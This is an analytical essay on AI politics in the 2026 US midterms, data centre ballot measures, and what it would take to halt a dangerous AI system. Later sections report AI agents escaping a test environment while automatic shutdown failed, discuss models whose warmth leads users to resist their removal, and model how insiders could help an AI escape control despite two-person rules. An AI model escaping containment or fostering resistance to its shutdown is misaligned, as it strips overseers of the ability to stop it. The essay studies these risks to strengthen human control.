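Business also gets its way more often when voters pay little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper (2011) studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, because voters ignored the subject and politicians relied on the managers' expertise. Business had a much harder time over executive pay, which angered the public. The difference was salience, the weight people give an issue when voting.

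Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why companies are often better organised than everyone else. Suppose a rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and benefit 250 million adults by $4 each (both figures are invented), so that each side has $1 billion at stake. Any one of the companies would gain by spending $20 million to defeat the rule, even if the other four paid nothing. No adult would gain by spending even $5 to defend it, and each would get the $4 anyway if other people defended it. Preventing human extinction is an extreme case of this problem, since it benefits everyone alive whether or not they helped.

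### Data centres on the ballot

These theories can be applied to some extent to the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won the House and the Senate, which gave President Trump an opposition Congress for his last two years. At least seven Republican Senate seats changed hands, including one in Kansas, where Democrats had not won a Senate race since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

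On the same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. The industry lost 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four towns there, including Conneaut and Defiance, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five places, including Granville and Piqua, banned them outright. One Wisconsin community will now hold a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some of the measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres.

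This is about as direct as public influence gets, and it came fast. Data centres were practically a non-issue as recently as 2025, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), which counts two industry wins instead of one. In October 2026, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres.

Local opposition to data centres is poor evidence, though, that voters will act on a fear of being replaced. The concerns Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* are electricity costs, land use and local control, and Trapnell adds water and noise. People who live beside a proposed data centre are also the kind of group Olson expected to organise well, because they are few and each has a lot to lose. Their success is a bad guide to how hundreds of millions of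 people would do against a risk they all share.

The 40 local votes also do little to restrain AI, because a town that bans a data centre has no say over what a company trains elsewhere. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) reports the technology journalist Casey Newton's warning that AI labs can respond to a ban by moving their data centres to another state, another country or even into space. Building would still become slower and more expensive if enough places refused, whatever the voters' motives.

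### What the industry's money bought

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By late September 2026, AI developers and a handful of executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). In July, Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) described the committees backed by OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as aiming to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

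The industry was split, however. The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The Public First network, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. After the vote, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) put total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from committees that want light regulation and $44.4 million from committees that want more. It also covers Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and try to make AI money a liability for whoever takes it.

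| Spender | What it wants | Results in November 2026, from Gage |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, one national rulebook | Lost its three competitive bets; won in safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won; four of its five named Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI money made politically toxic | Every candidate they targeted lost |

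Olson's theory does not obviously predict that the side asking for regulation would spend more. That side did so largely because Anthropic, one of the companies facing regulation, funded it, and Anthropic could stop. Unions fit the theory better, since they already have members and dues and can add a new cause at little cost.

Stan reports that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Public First's results are the most useful evidence because it supported candidates from both parties for the same cause. If voters had been rewarding support for AI safety, its Republicans should have done well too. Party, rather than AI policy, explains the result in Florida's 25th district, where Scott Singer, a Republican backed by Public First, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

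The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also needs careful interpretation. It covers ten candidates, rather than the 11 people quote, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, and Gage herself says the effects of the money and the wave against the party are hard to separate. Only the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, cannot be explained by the wave.

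*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Most of the losses were crypto's, since more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on losers was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the crypto network Fairshake reported a misleadingly high win rate of about 92% by backing dozens of candidates who were going to win anyway. In competitive races, it won 10 of 18.

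The industry's opponents lost one race they cared about a great deal. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

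So the voters of that district did not reject AI safety, and the side that spent less won. It would also be a stretch to say that Leading the Future's spending decided the result, since a candidate can lose a primary for many reasons. But the spending may have deterred other state legislators, who now know that writing an AI law can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. Officials can anticipate how donors will react, as well as how voters will. It is impossible to know how many bills, if any, this has stopped, because nobody counts the bills that legislators decide not to write.

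Donors have to anticipate voters too. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign-finance observers he interviewed thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites a Data for Progress poll in which about three-quarters of voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to back a candidate with AI super PAC support. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' advertisements mostly avoided mentioning AI. Culpepper's work suggests that a company hoping to keep AI regulation a quiet subject would behave like this. But Public First, which wants regulation, also avoided the subject, so the simpler explanation is that other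 subjects won more votes.

### What the voters had in mind

Before the election, an NBC News poll found that only 3% of voters considered AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. On election day, 56% told NBC's exit pollsters that the subject was a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible, although Reason takes the second as a rebuttal of the first. A voter can have only one most important issue but many major factors, especially when a pollster reads them out. Accounts also differ on what the exit poll asked about. Gage describes the subject as AI and data centres, whereas Reason describes it as AI data centres, which would leave out voters who worried about superintelligence but had no opinion on data centres.

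CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities, nationally and in every Senate battleground, opposed a data centre in their own community. Most of those opponents voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still predominantly voted for Republicans. Their opposition did not decide their vote, so a politician who noticed this could ignore it without losing many of their votes.

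In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Husted after calling him "the face of data centers". Exit polling by CBS News (2026) found that people who opposed data centres in their community voted for Brown, but so did younger voters, independents and people who thought the economy was bad. Many voters must have belonged to more than one of these groups. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a poll released by the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The poll shows which party voters preferred on data centres, but not how many would have voted differently if data centres had not been an issue.

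PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with platforms that took a hard line on data centres. But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who put data centres at the front of their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason suggests that all candidates had turned against data centres by then, so attacking them no longer set anyone apart. If so, officials had anticipated what voters wanted, and the issue had more influence than the results show. Alternatively, the message may simply have been weak, or the candidates who tried it may have been those in difficult races.

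The content of the campaign is the best indication of what AI meant to voters. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026), from an advocacy group that wants tighter control of technology companies, found advertisements about technology in 136 races for Congress or governor. The group had found only two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, with Republicans portrayed as giving tax breaks to rich companies while electricity bills rose. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, but the group's listed search terms include "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", and nothing about superintelligence or losing control of AI. The count is therefore a good measure of anger at technology companies but hardly measures fear about human survival.

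Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) goes further and argues that the members of Congress most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose. Newsweek had scored every member's record on AI, and it classed 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans it had counted as "boosters". But this figure doesn't show how likely boosters were to lose. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of the defeated ones would be too, even if AI had not affected anyone's vote.

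Michigan's Senate race, which Abdul El-Sayed won, comes closest to a vote on AI risk. Curi reports that El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, and that he called AI the most important issue of the election. A candidate can therefore hold those positions and win in a battleground state. But he also tied AI to jobs and affordability, and he ran as a Democrat in a year when the party won even in South Carolina, so his victory can't show that the ban gained him votes.

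Electricity prices, the cost of living, the war with Iran, corruption and an unpopular president can explain nearly all of the 3 November election results. Most Americans say they fear losing control to AI, and that fear may have contributed to the results, but it isn't needed to explain any of them.

### The laws that followed, and the one that did not

The states have done more than Congress to regulate AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder one, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025, after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul cut its fines and brought it closer to California's law.

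Public opinion probably helped these laws pass by making it safe to vote yes, but it did not decide what they required. Both passed before the data centre backlash made AI a major election issue, when few voters could have named either bill. A small number of legislators, advocates and companies settled the details, and the industry won large concessions, much as Culpepper would expect on an issue that gets little public attention.

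Legislators could write such laws and still win election. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November, and so did Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored in Colorado what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. Of the three, only Bores did not win a seat.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by the midterms, although large majorities of the public supported regulation. It could not even agree on protecting households from higher electricity bills, a more popular cause. Husted sponsored a bill to stop data centres from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households, in what Newsweek calls a last-ditch effort to turn the politics of AI around, but the bill failed and he lost his seat.

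The industry did not get the law it wanted either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked most state AI regulation for years, and Leading the Future was still campaigning for a single set of national rules in November 2026. Gridlock preserves existing law, so it kept the companies free of federal rules but also left the states' rules in place.

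Newsroom America reports the journalist Shakeel Hashim's prediction that a bill regulating frontier models will pass in the first months of 2027, and that Trump might sign it. Newton is more cautious, because Congress spent years arguing about social media after 2016 without meaningfully regulating it, which left the job to judges and juries. Newsweek's scores are another reason for doubt. The average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress held similar positions on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and Democrats averaged 1.97. A change in the majority party should therefore change policy on data centres substantially, but it might change policy on dangerous AI systems very little unless the new majority's views differ from those of its predecessors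 or its members think voters now expect more.

### If the public stopped objecting

If many more Americans came to accept replacement by AI, the direct effect on the law would depend on whether they changed their opinion or only stopped basing their votes on it.

In an invented example, 70% of voters want AI restrained and three in ten of those would change their vote over it, which is 21% of the electorate. If a seventh of the opponents came to like the idea of AI rule, opposition would fall to 60% and the share of the electorate who would change their vote would fall to 18%. If nobody changed their opinion but half of the people ready to change their vote decided that voting on the issue was pointless, opposition would stay at 70% but that share would fall to 10.5%. In this example, the loss of hope reduces the pressure on politicians far more than the change in opinion does. The Republicans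 who opposed data centres and voted Republican anyway show that politicians can already discount a large majority when it doesn't vote on the issue.

If the public had accepted replacement by AI, federal law up to 2026 would probably have been little different, because Congress passed no comprehensive AI law even though the public strongly favoured one. Organised interests, helped by the ordinary difficulty of passing a bill, were enough to prevent it. State laws depended more on public opinion. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect them, and might not have done so if senators had expected no complaints, although they also had their own reasons to defend their states' powers.

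The public's acceptance matters more from 2027, when a new majority that campaigned against technology companies has to decide whether its complaint includes frontier AI. If voters care only about their electricity bills, Congress can satisfy them by making data centres pay for their own power, and the companies could agree to that without changing the systems they train. Public opinion therefore shapes the parts of AI law that voters notice. If the public is indifferent to the rest, a few executives and investors would settle it among themselves. The companies that want light regulation would not automatically win, because Anthropic and its allies have been spending on the other side.

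## Public acceptance and the power to halt a dangerous system

Congress can spend years on an AI bill, but somebody might have to stop a dangerous system within hours. According to the reply, public opinion determines how much political room there is to stop it. How much public opinion matters depends on what a halt requires besides political will.

### What a halt needs

Somebody must notice the danger. Somebody must have the legal authority to order a stop, and must be willing to bear the cost of giving the order. Engineers must then carry it out, and the halt must last until the danger has passed. A failure at any point leaves the system running or lets it start again, so the chance of a successful halt is a product:

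H = n × a × w × e × d

Here *n* is the probability that somebody notices the danger in time, *a* that someone has the authority to order a halt, *w* that this person is willing to do so, *e* that the order takes effect, and *d* that the halt lasts. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose these probabilities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 (all invented). The chance of a successful halt is then 5.4%. If public alarm doubled the willingness to act, it would rise to 10.8%. But if the chance that anyone had authority were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same doubling would raise the chance of a halt only from about 1.1% to 2.2%. Public alarm adds five times as much in the first case because somebody is five times as likely to have the power to act on it.

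| Requirement | Who mostly determines it | Influence of public views |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Company staff and outside testers | Very little |
| Legal authority | Legislatures and courts | Slow, through laws passed before the emergency |
| Willingness | The official or executive who decides | Direct |
| Carrying out the order | Engineers and data centre operators | Very little |
| Duration | Whoever can lift the order | Direct |

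Voters can demand more safety testing but can't ensure that it works. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

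Carrying out an order to halt a system is also mostly a technical matter. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Greater public fear of AI would not have shortened that delay. An insider could also obstruct an order, and the company's own controls are the defence against that.

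Company executives have the clearest authority to halt a dangerous system, since they need no new law to stop their own model. A government may need a new law, and public opinion can help to get one passed, but only before the emergency. Once a crisis has begun, public opinion mostly affects whether the person in charge dares to act and how long the halt lasts. Keeping a halt in place may be harder than starting one, because a successful halt prevents the catastrophe that would have shown why it was needed, while its drawbacks remain visible. Wlezien's thermostat model also predicts that people will want less restriction once they have some.

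### How acceptance narrows the room

An official who orders a halt pays for it at once, in lost revenue, angry users and ridicule if the alarm looks false. An official who does nothing pays only if something goes wrong or if voters punish the inaction itself. Considering political penalties alone, the official will order the halt if:

q × B + F > C

C is the penalty for halting, B is the penalty for having allowed a disaster, and q is the official's estimate of the chance of one. F is the penalty for visibly ignoring a warning, whether or not a disaster follows. If F is zero and q is 5%, the blame for a disaster has to be more than 20 times as heavy as the blame for a halt for the penalties to favor halting.

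This arrangement fails in an extinction, because nobody would be left to vote the official out. A permanent loss of human control might leave elections in place but make them meaningless. B is therefore close to zero for the outcomes that matter most here, and almost all electoral pressure has to come from F. Voters have to punish officials for ignoring warnings before anything has gone wrong. People who welcome AI rule or are resigned to it won't do that, which is probably the best argument for treating resignation as a form of acceptance.

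Officials have other motives, since they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and many would want to prevent one even if it meant losing their jobs. But an official who is unsure whether the danger is real can easily find reasons to wait for more evidence, and those reasons are more attractive when the public doesn't mind waiting.

Users can also be an obstacle to halting a system, because those who rely on it for work or company lose something definite when it stops, while the benefit of a halt is spread over everyone and is hard to see. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that emotional attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can change or remove a system, because users come to experience a safety measure as the loss of a companion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement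 can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment a safety problem. A company can bring this about without the AI planning it, by training a model to be warm because customers like warmth.

Claims that AI systems have interests can make shutting one down seem morally wrong as well as expensive. Anthis and colleagues found that in 2023, one in five American adults believed some existing AI systems were sentient. If switching off such a system resembles killing, the official who orders it has to justify a killing with evidence that may be uncertain.

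The objection is much stronger against deleting a system than against pausing it. Engineers can stop a model, keep its weights and run it again years later, which no one can do with a dead person. Societies also confine people with dangerous infections, even though those people have every right that anyone has proposed for AI. So a person could believe that AI systems matter morally and still support an emergency halt. Legal rights would be a bigger obstacle than moral concern. If the law allowed someone to sue on an AI's behalf, a judge might suspend a stop order while hearing the case, and the dispute would then be about who had the authority to halt the system as well as whether they were willing to do it.

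### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best real case of users resisting the removal of an AI system concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users, giving them almost no time to adjust.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a new model, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI then restored GPT-4o as an option, within days according to Lai and in less than 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational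 style and warmth.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* says OpenAI had restored the model for paying users, so if the company counted all ChatGPT users, many of them could not have chosen it.

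The visible protest came from a small group. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag on the social network X between August 2025 and March 2026. These came from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten posts per account. Lai's sample, from nine days in August 2025, has 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, or about four per account. Neither count includes people who cancelled their subscriptions or complained to OpenAI privately, who may have influenced the company more.

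The protest peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI carried out, rather than in August, when the company gave way. OpenAI probably responded differently because a concession was easier to make and more useful in August. It had surprised paying customers then, and it could calm them by putting an old model back on the menu. By February it had given about two weeks' notice, most users had moved on, and newer models let people adjust how warm the replies were. A small, intense group could win an easy concession for six months, but it could not block the retirement permanently.

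People gave mixed reasons. Lai and a second coder found emotional attachment in about 27% of the August posts and dependence on the model for work in about 13%. Lai also thinks that forcibly taking away users' choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest over rights, but found only a correlation between the two. In Wu's larger collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% complained that nothing equivalent had replaced the model. About 12% of the posts that made a demand concerned rights and welfare. That category covers human users as well as AI, so we can't tell from it how many people thought that OpenAI had wronged GPT-4o. Wu's percentages are rough because Wu used an AI model to classify the posts and had not finished checking its reliability.

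Resistance may also vary by country. Naito sorted 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones and 38% of the English ones. The sample is tiny and comes mostly from X. If the difference is real, a halt that American users would only complain about mildly could meet much stronger opposition in Japan.

A person can want an old chatbot back without wanting AI to replace humanity, so even a poll that counted successionists perfectly would miss some of the people most likely to fight a halt. In the dispute over GPT-4o, members of the public were trying to save the model and an insider wanted it gone, which doesn't fit the picture of reckless insiders and a cautious public. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called the model insufficiently aligned and hoped that it would die soon.

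### Why an emergency would be different

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it did not tell users that the model threatened anyone's survival, although it had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with the older model. A government with evidence of a serious danger could publish that evidence, and many users who would fight a commercial decision might accept an emergency one. But they would have to believe the government, and people who have spent months confiding in a chatbot may trust the chatbot more than the government.

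The retirement wasn't a complete halt either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that the model stayed available through the API, which lets outside developers build on OpenAI's models. Wu adds that on 17 February the company withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT from the API but kept an older fixed version. That is a reasonable compromise for a popular product, but it would leave a dangerous system in use.

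Some features of an emergency would make the backlash worse. Naito recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a short overlap between the old and new models, so that users can adjust. OpenAI did some of this in 2026, and it may have helped, but none of it would be possible if a system had to stop the same day. In February 2026 users also had newer models to move to, whereas a halt that covered a whole class of systems might leave everyone with older, weaker ones. People who had given much of their job to an AI agent would then lose money as well as an AI they liked talking to.

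The most dangerous system might have no public users. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, no customer lost a product, because a model in training is not yet on sale. User attachment makes it harder to stop systems that companies have already released, but it does little to protect a model inside a lab, where executives who want to stop the work can do so without anyone's permission.

### When the public wants a halt and may not get one

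Public support for a halt would not remove the other obstacles. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, President Trump favours rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has been open to more guardrails. If the United States stopped alone, it alone would give up the benefits, and a Chinese lab might still build the same thing. Each government could prefer a joint halt to a race and still refuse to go first. American voters can press their president to stop, but that would not give him a reason to trust that China would stop too.

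Rivalry is a much better argument against halting a whole class of systems than against halting a single system. If a particular model has escaped its test environment and its makers can't control it, keeping it running gives them hardly any lead over China. Stopping all frontier training would mean giving up far more, and the pressure to resume would grow every month that a rival kept going.

Investment could also weaken public support for a halt. The AI boom has lifted share prices, as Swenson notes, and many voters have retirement savings in shares. People who support a halt beforehand may change their minds if it reduces the value of their savings. The polls are consistent with this, since CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

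Companies that tried to slow down together could also face antitrust claims. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in an essay for industry-wide cooperation to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly reduce what customers get for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing alone and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

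Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to private agreements between rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had anticipated this antitrust problem, and wrote that it would help if the government mediated the companies' discussions or at least enabled them.

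Even if the suit failed, it could make company lawyers nervous about any joint pause. Executives who wanted a halt could then each stop alone and fall behind the others, or they could ask the government to make every company stop. Because a government has to worry about voters, the antitrust risk makes public opinion more important to an industry-wide halt than it would be if the chief executives could agree on one privately. The antitrust risk makes no difference to a company that stops one of its own models.

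### Whether anyone has gained the authority to stop a system

Several initiatives in late 2026 promised human control over AI. Governments may already have emergency powers they could use to stop a system, so each initiative should be judged by whether it would add new ones.

A lawsuit comes closest to giving the public the power to halt a dangerous system. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. One of the four, Public Citizen, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The nonprofits rely on a California law against unfair competition, and Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. They say they have had to divert resources from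 other work to deal with the harms. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the complaint calls unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November.

If the judge granted the order, it would be a real power to halt, enforceable against five of the leading companies. It would depend very little on public opinion, because four organisations can bring a case without majority support. But the judge would first have to accept that a law about business conduct covers the development of superintelligence. The companies would almost certainly appeal, and a California court can't stop a lab in China. This kind of lawsuit is also poorly suited to an emergency. A court can issue a temporary order quickly, but it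 needs evidence, and the company that built a model will usually hold the best evidence that it has become dangerous.

The British government has proposed an international agreement instead. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

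- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Reporting and independent checks would make it more likely that somebody notices a danger. The promise that people can "step in" comes closest to a power to halt a system, but the announcement does not specify who would step in, under what law, or what would happen to a company that refused. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent, though the request does not bind them. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement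 before it introduces a dedicated domestic AI law. As proposed, the compact gives nobody the power to stop a system, but it could eventually lead to such a power if the countries that signed it wrote one into their own laws.

Burnham said he was alarmed by conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs. Expert warnings may therefore have influenced him more than voters did, though he is unlikely to have made the speech if he had expected the public to object.

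The American and Chinese statements are even vaguer. At a White House summit in September, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

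The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both kept the promise, it would apply to armed forces and not to a company training a model for sale. The safety channel may be more useful, because each government could use it to warn the other about a dangerous system or to propose that both stop at once. The government that received the warning would still need the power to halt its own companies and a leader willing to use it.

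## What shared controls do to one insider's leverage

Voters and legislators cannot react fast enough to stop an engineer who decides to copy a frontier model's weights. The reply to the insider argument works only if something else stops that engineer, and its fourth premise is that multi-party control does. The idea comes from the armed forces, which have used it for more than sixty years to guard nuclear weapons.

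### From nuclear weapons to model weights

In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, studied the risk that a disturbed or disloyal serviceman might set off a nuclear weapon without orders. They recommended, among other things, that arming a weapon should take at least two people. The American military's two-person rule goes further by forbidding anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon and requiring both people present to know the task well enough to notice if their partner does something wrong.

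Minuteman missile crews worked under a stricter version during the Cold War. Two officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both. An immediate launch also required crews in two control centres to agree, but any one crew could cancel a launch that another had begun.

The two-person rule has never bound the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Requiring two people at the bottom of a chain of command protects against a rogue officer, but a rogue commander can still order an attack alone.

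RAND (2024) applied the idea to AI in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies. It sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below. A company at level two already guards its data centres and logs every sensitive action, but RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks it still faces. Protection against them begins at level three:

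| Action | What RAND recommends at level three |
|---|---|
| Changing sensitive code | Approval by at least two people |
| Copying the full weights | Approval each time by several people, including a senior executive; no more than 20 people able to make copies |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | No more than 50 people |
| Running one's own code on the weights, with limits on what comes out | No more than 100 people |

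At this level, nobody has permanent access, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen, even if that causes long delays. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought a company could secure its weights only by cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Researchers would also have to change much of how they work, which gives a company in a race a reason to delay the controls.

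### What Anthropic has promised

RAND's proposals were only advice. Anthropic addressed the same problem in October 2024, when it published a non-binding description of the safeguards it planned for more dangerous models. These included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights. Staff would have to give a reason and get approval, and would then receive only temporary access with as few permissions as possible.

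In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for those models so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger Anthropic had in mind for weapons such as biological ones came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and the few employees capable of stealing one would not change that danger much. This reasoning is sensible for weapons, but it does not apply to a successionist who wants to free a system, since a single copy might be enough. The narrower standard did not require Anthropic to remove any control it already had.

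Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version recommends that every frontier developer be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the highest access could not do much to cause a catastrophe. This recommendation applies once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions or monitoring for everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", but says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. At that stage, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by insiders.

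When an action requires a colleague's signature, the colleague can prevent it by refusing to sign. Logging only lets others discover the action, perhaps too late to undo it. But logs cover far more, because no company could require two signatures on everything its researchers do.

Like G42's framework, these documents are better evidence that companies intend to use multi-party control than that it prevents staff from getting access alone. Companies have good reason to keep security details private, so their actual controls may be better than the published ones. But anyone who dismisses the insider argument because of these controls is mostly relying on the companies' own claims about them.

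### The arithmetic of consent

Call an insider a sympathiser if they would approve an action that helped an AI system escape human control. Suppose that 5% of staff are sympathisers. The figure is invented. It matches one of Andrew Critch's guesses, but his were about opinions rather than willingness to act. If one person can act alone, a randomly chosen member of staff will be willing 5% of the time. If the action needs two people, and the company assigns them at random, the chance that both are sympathisers is:

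P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of sympathisers and ρ is the correlation between two colleagues' views. The correlation is 0 if one colleague's view doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 if the two always agree.

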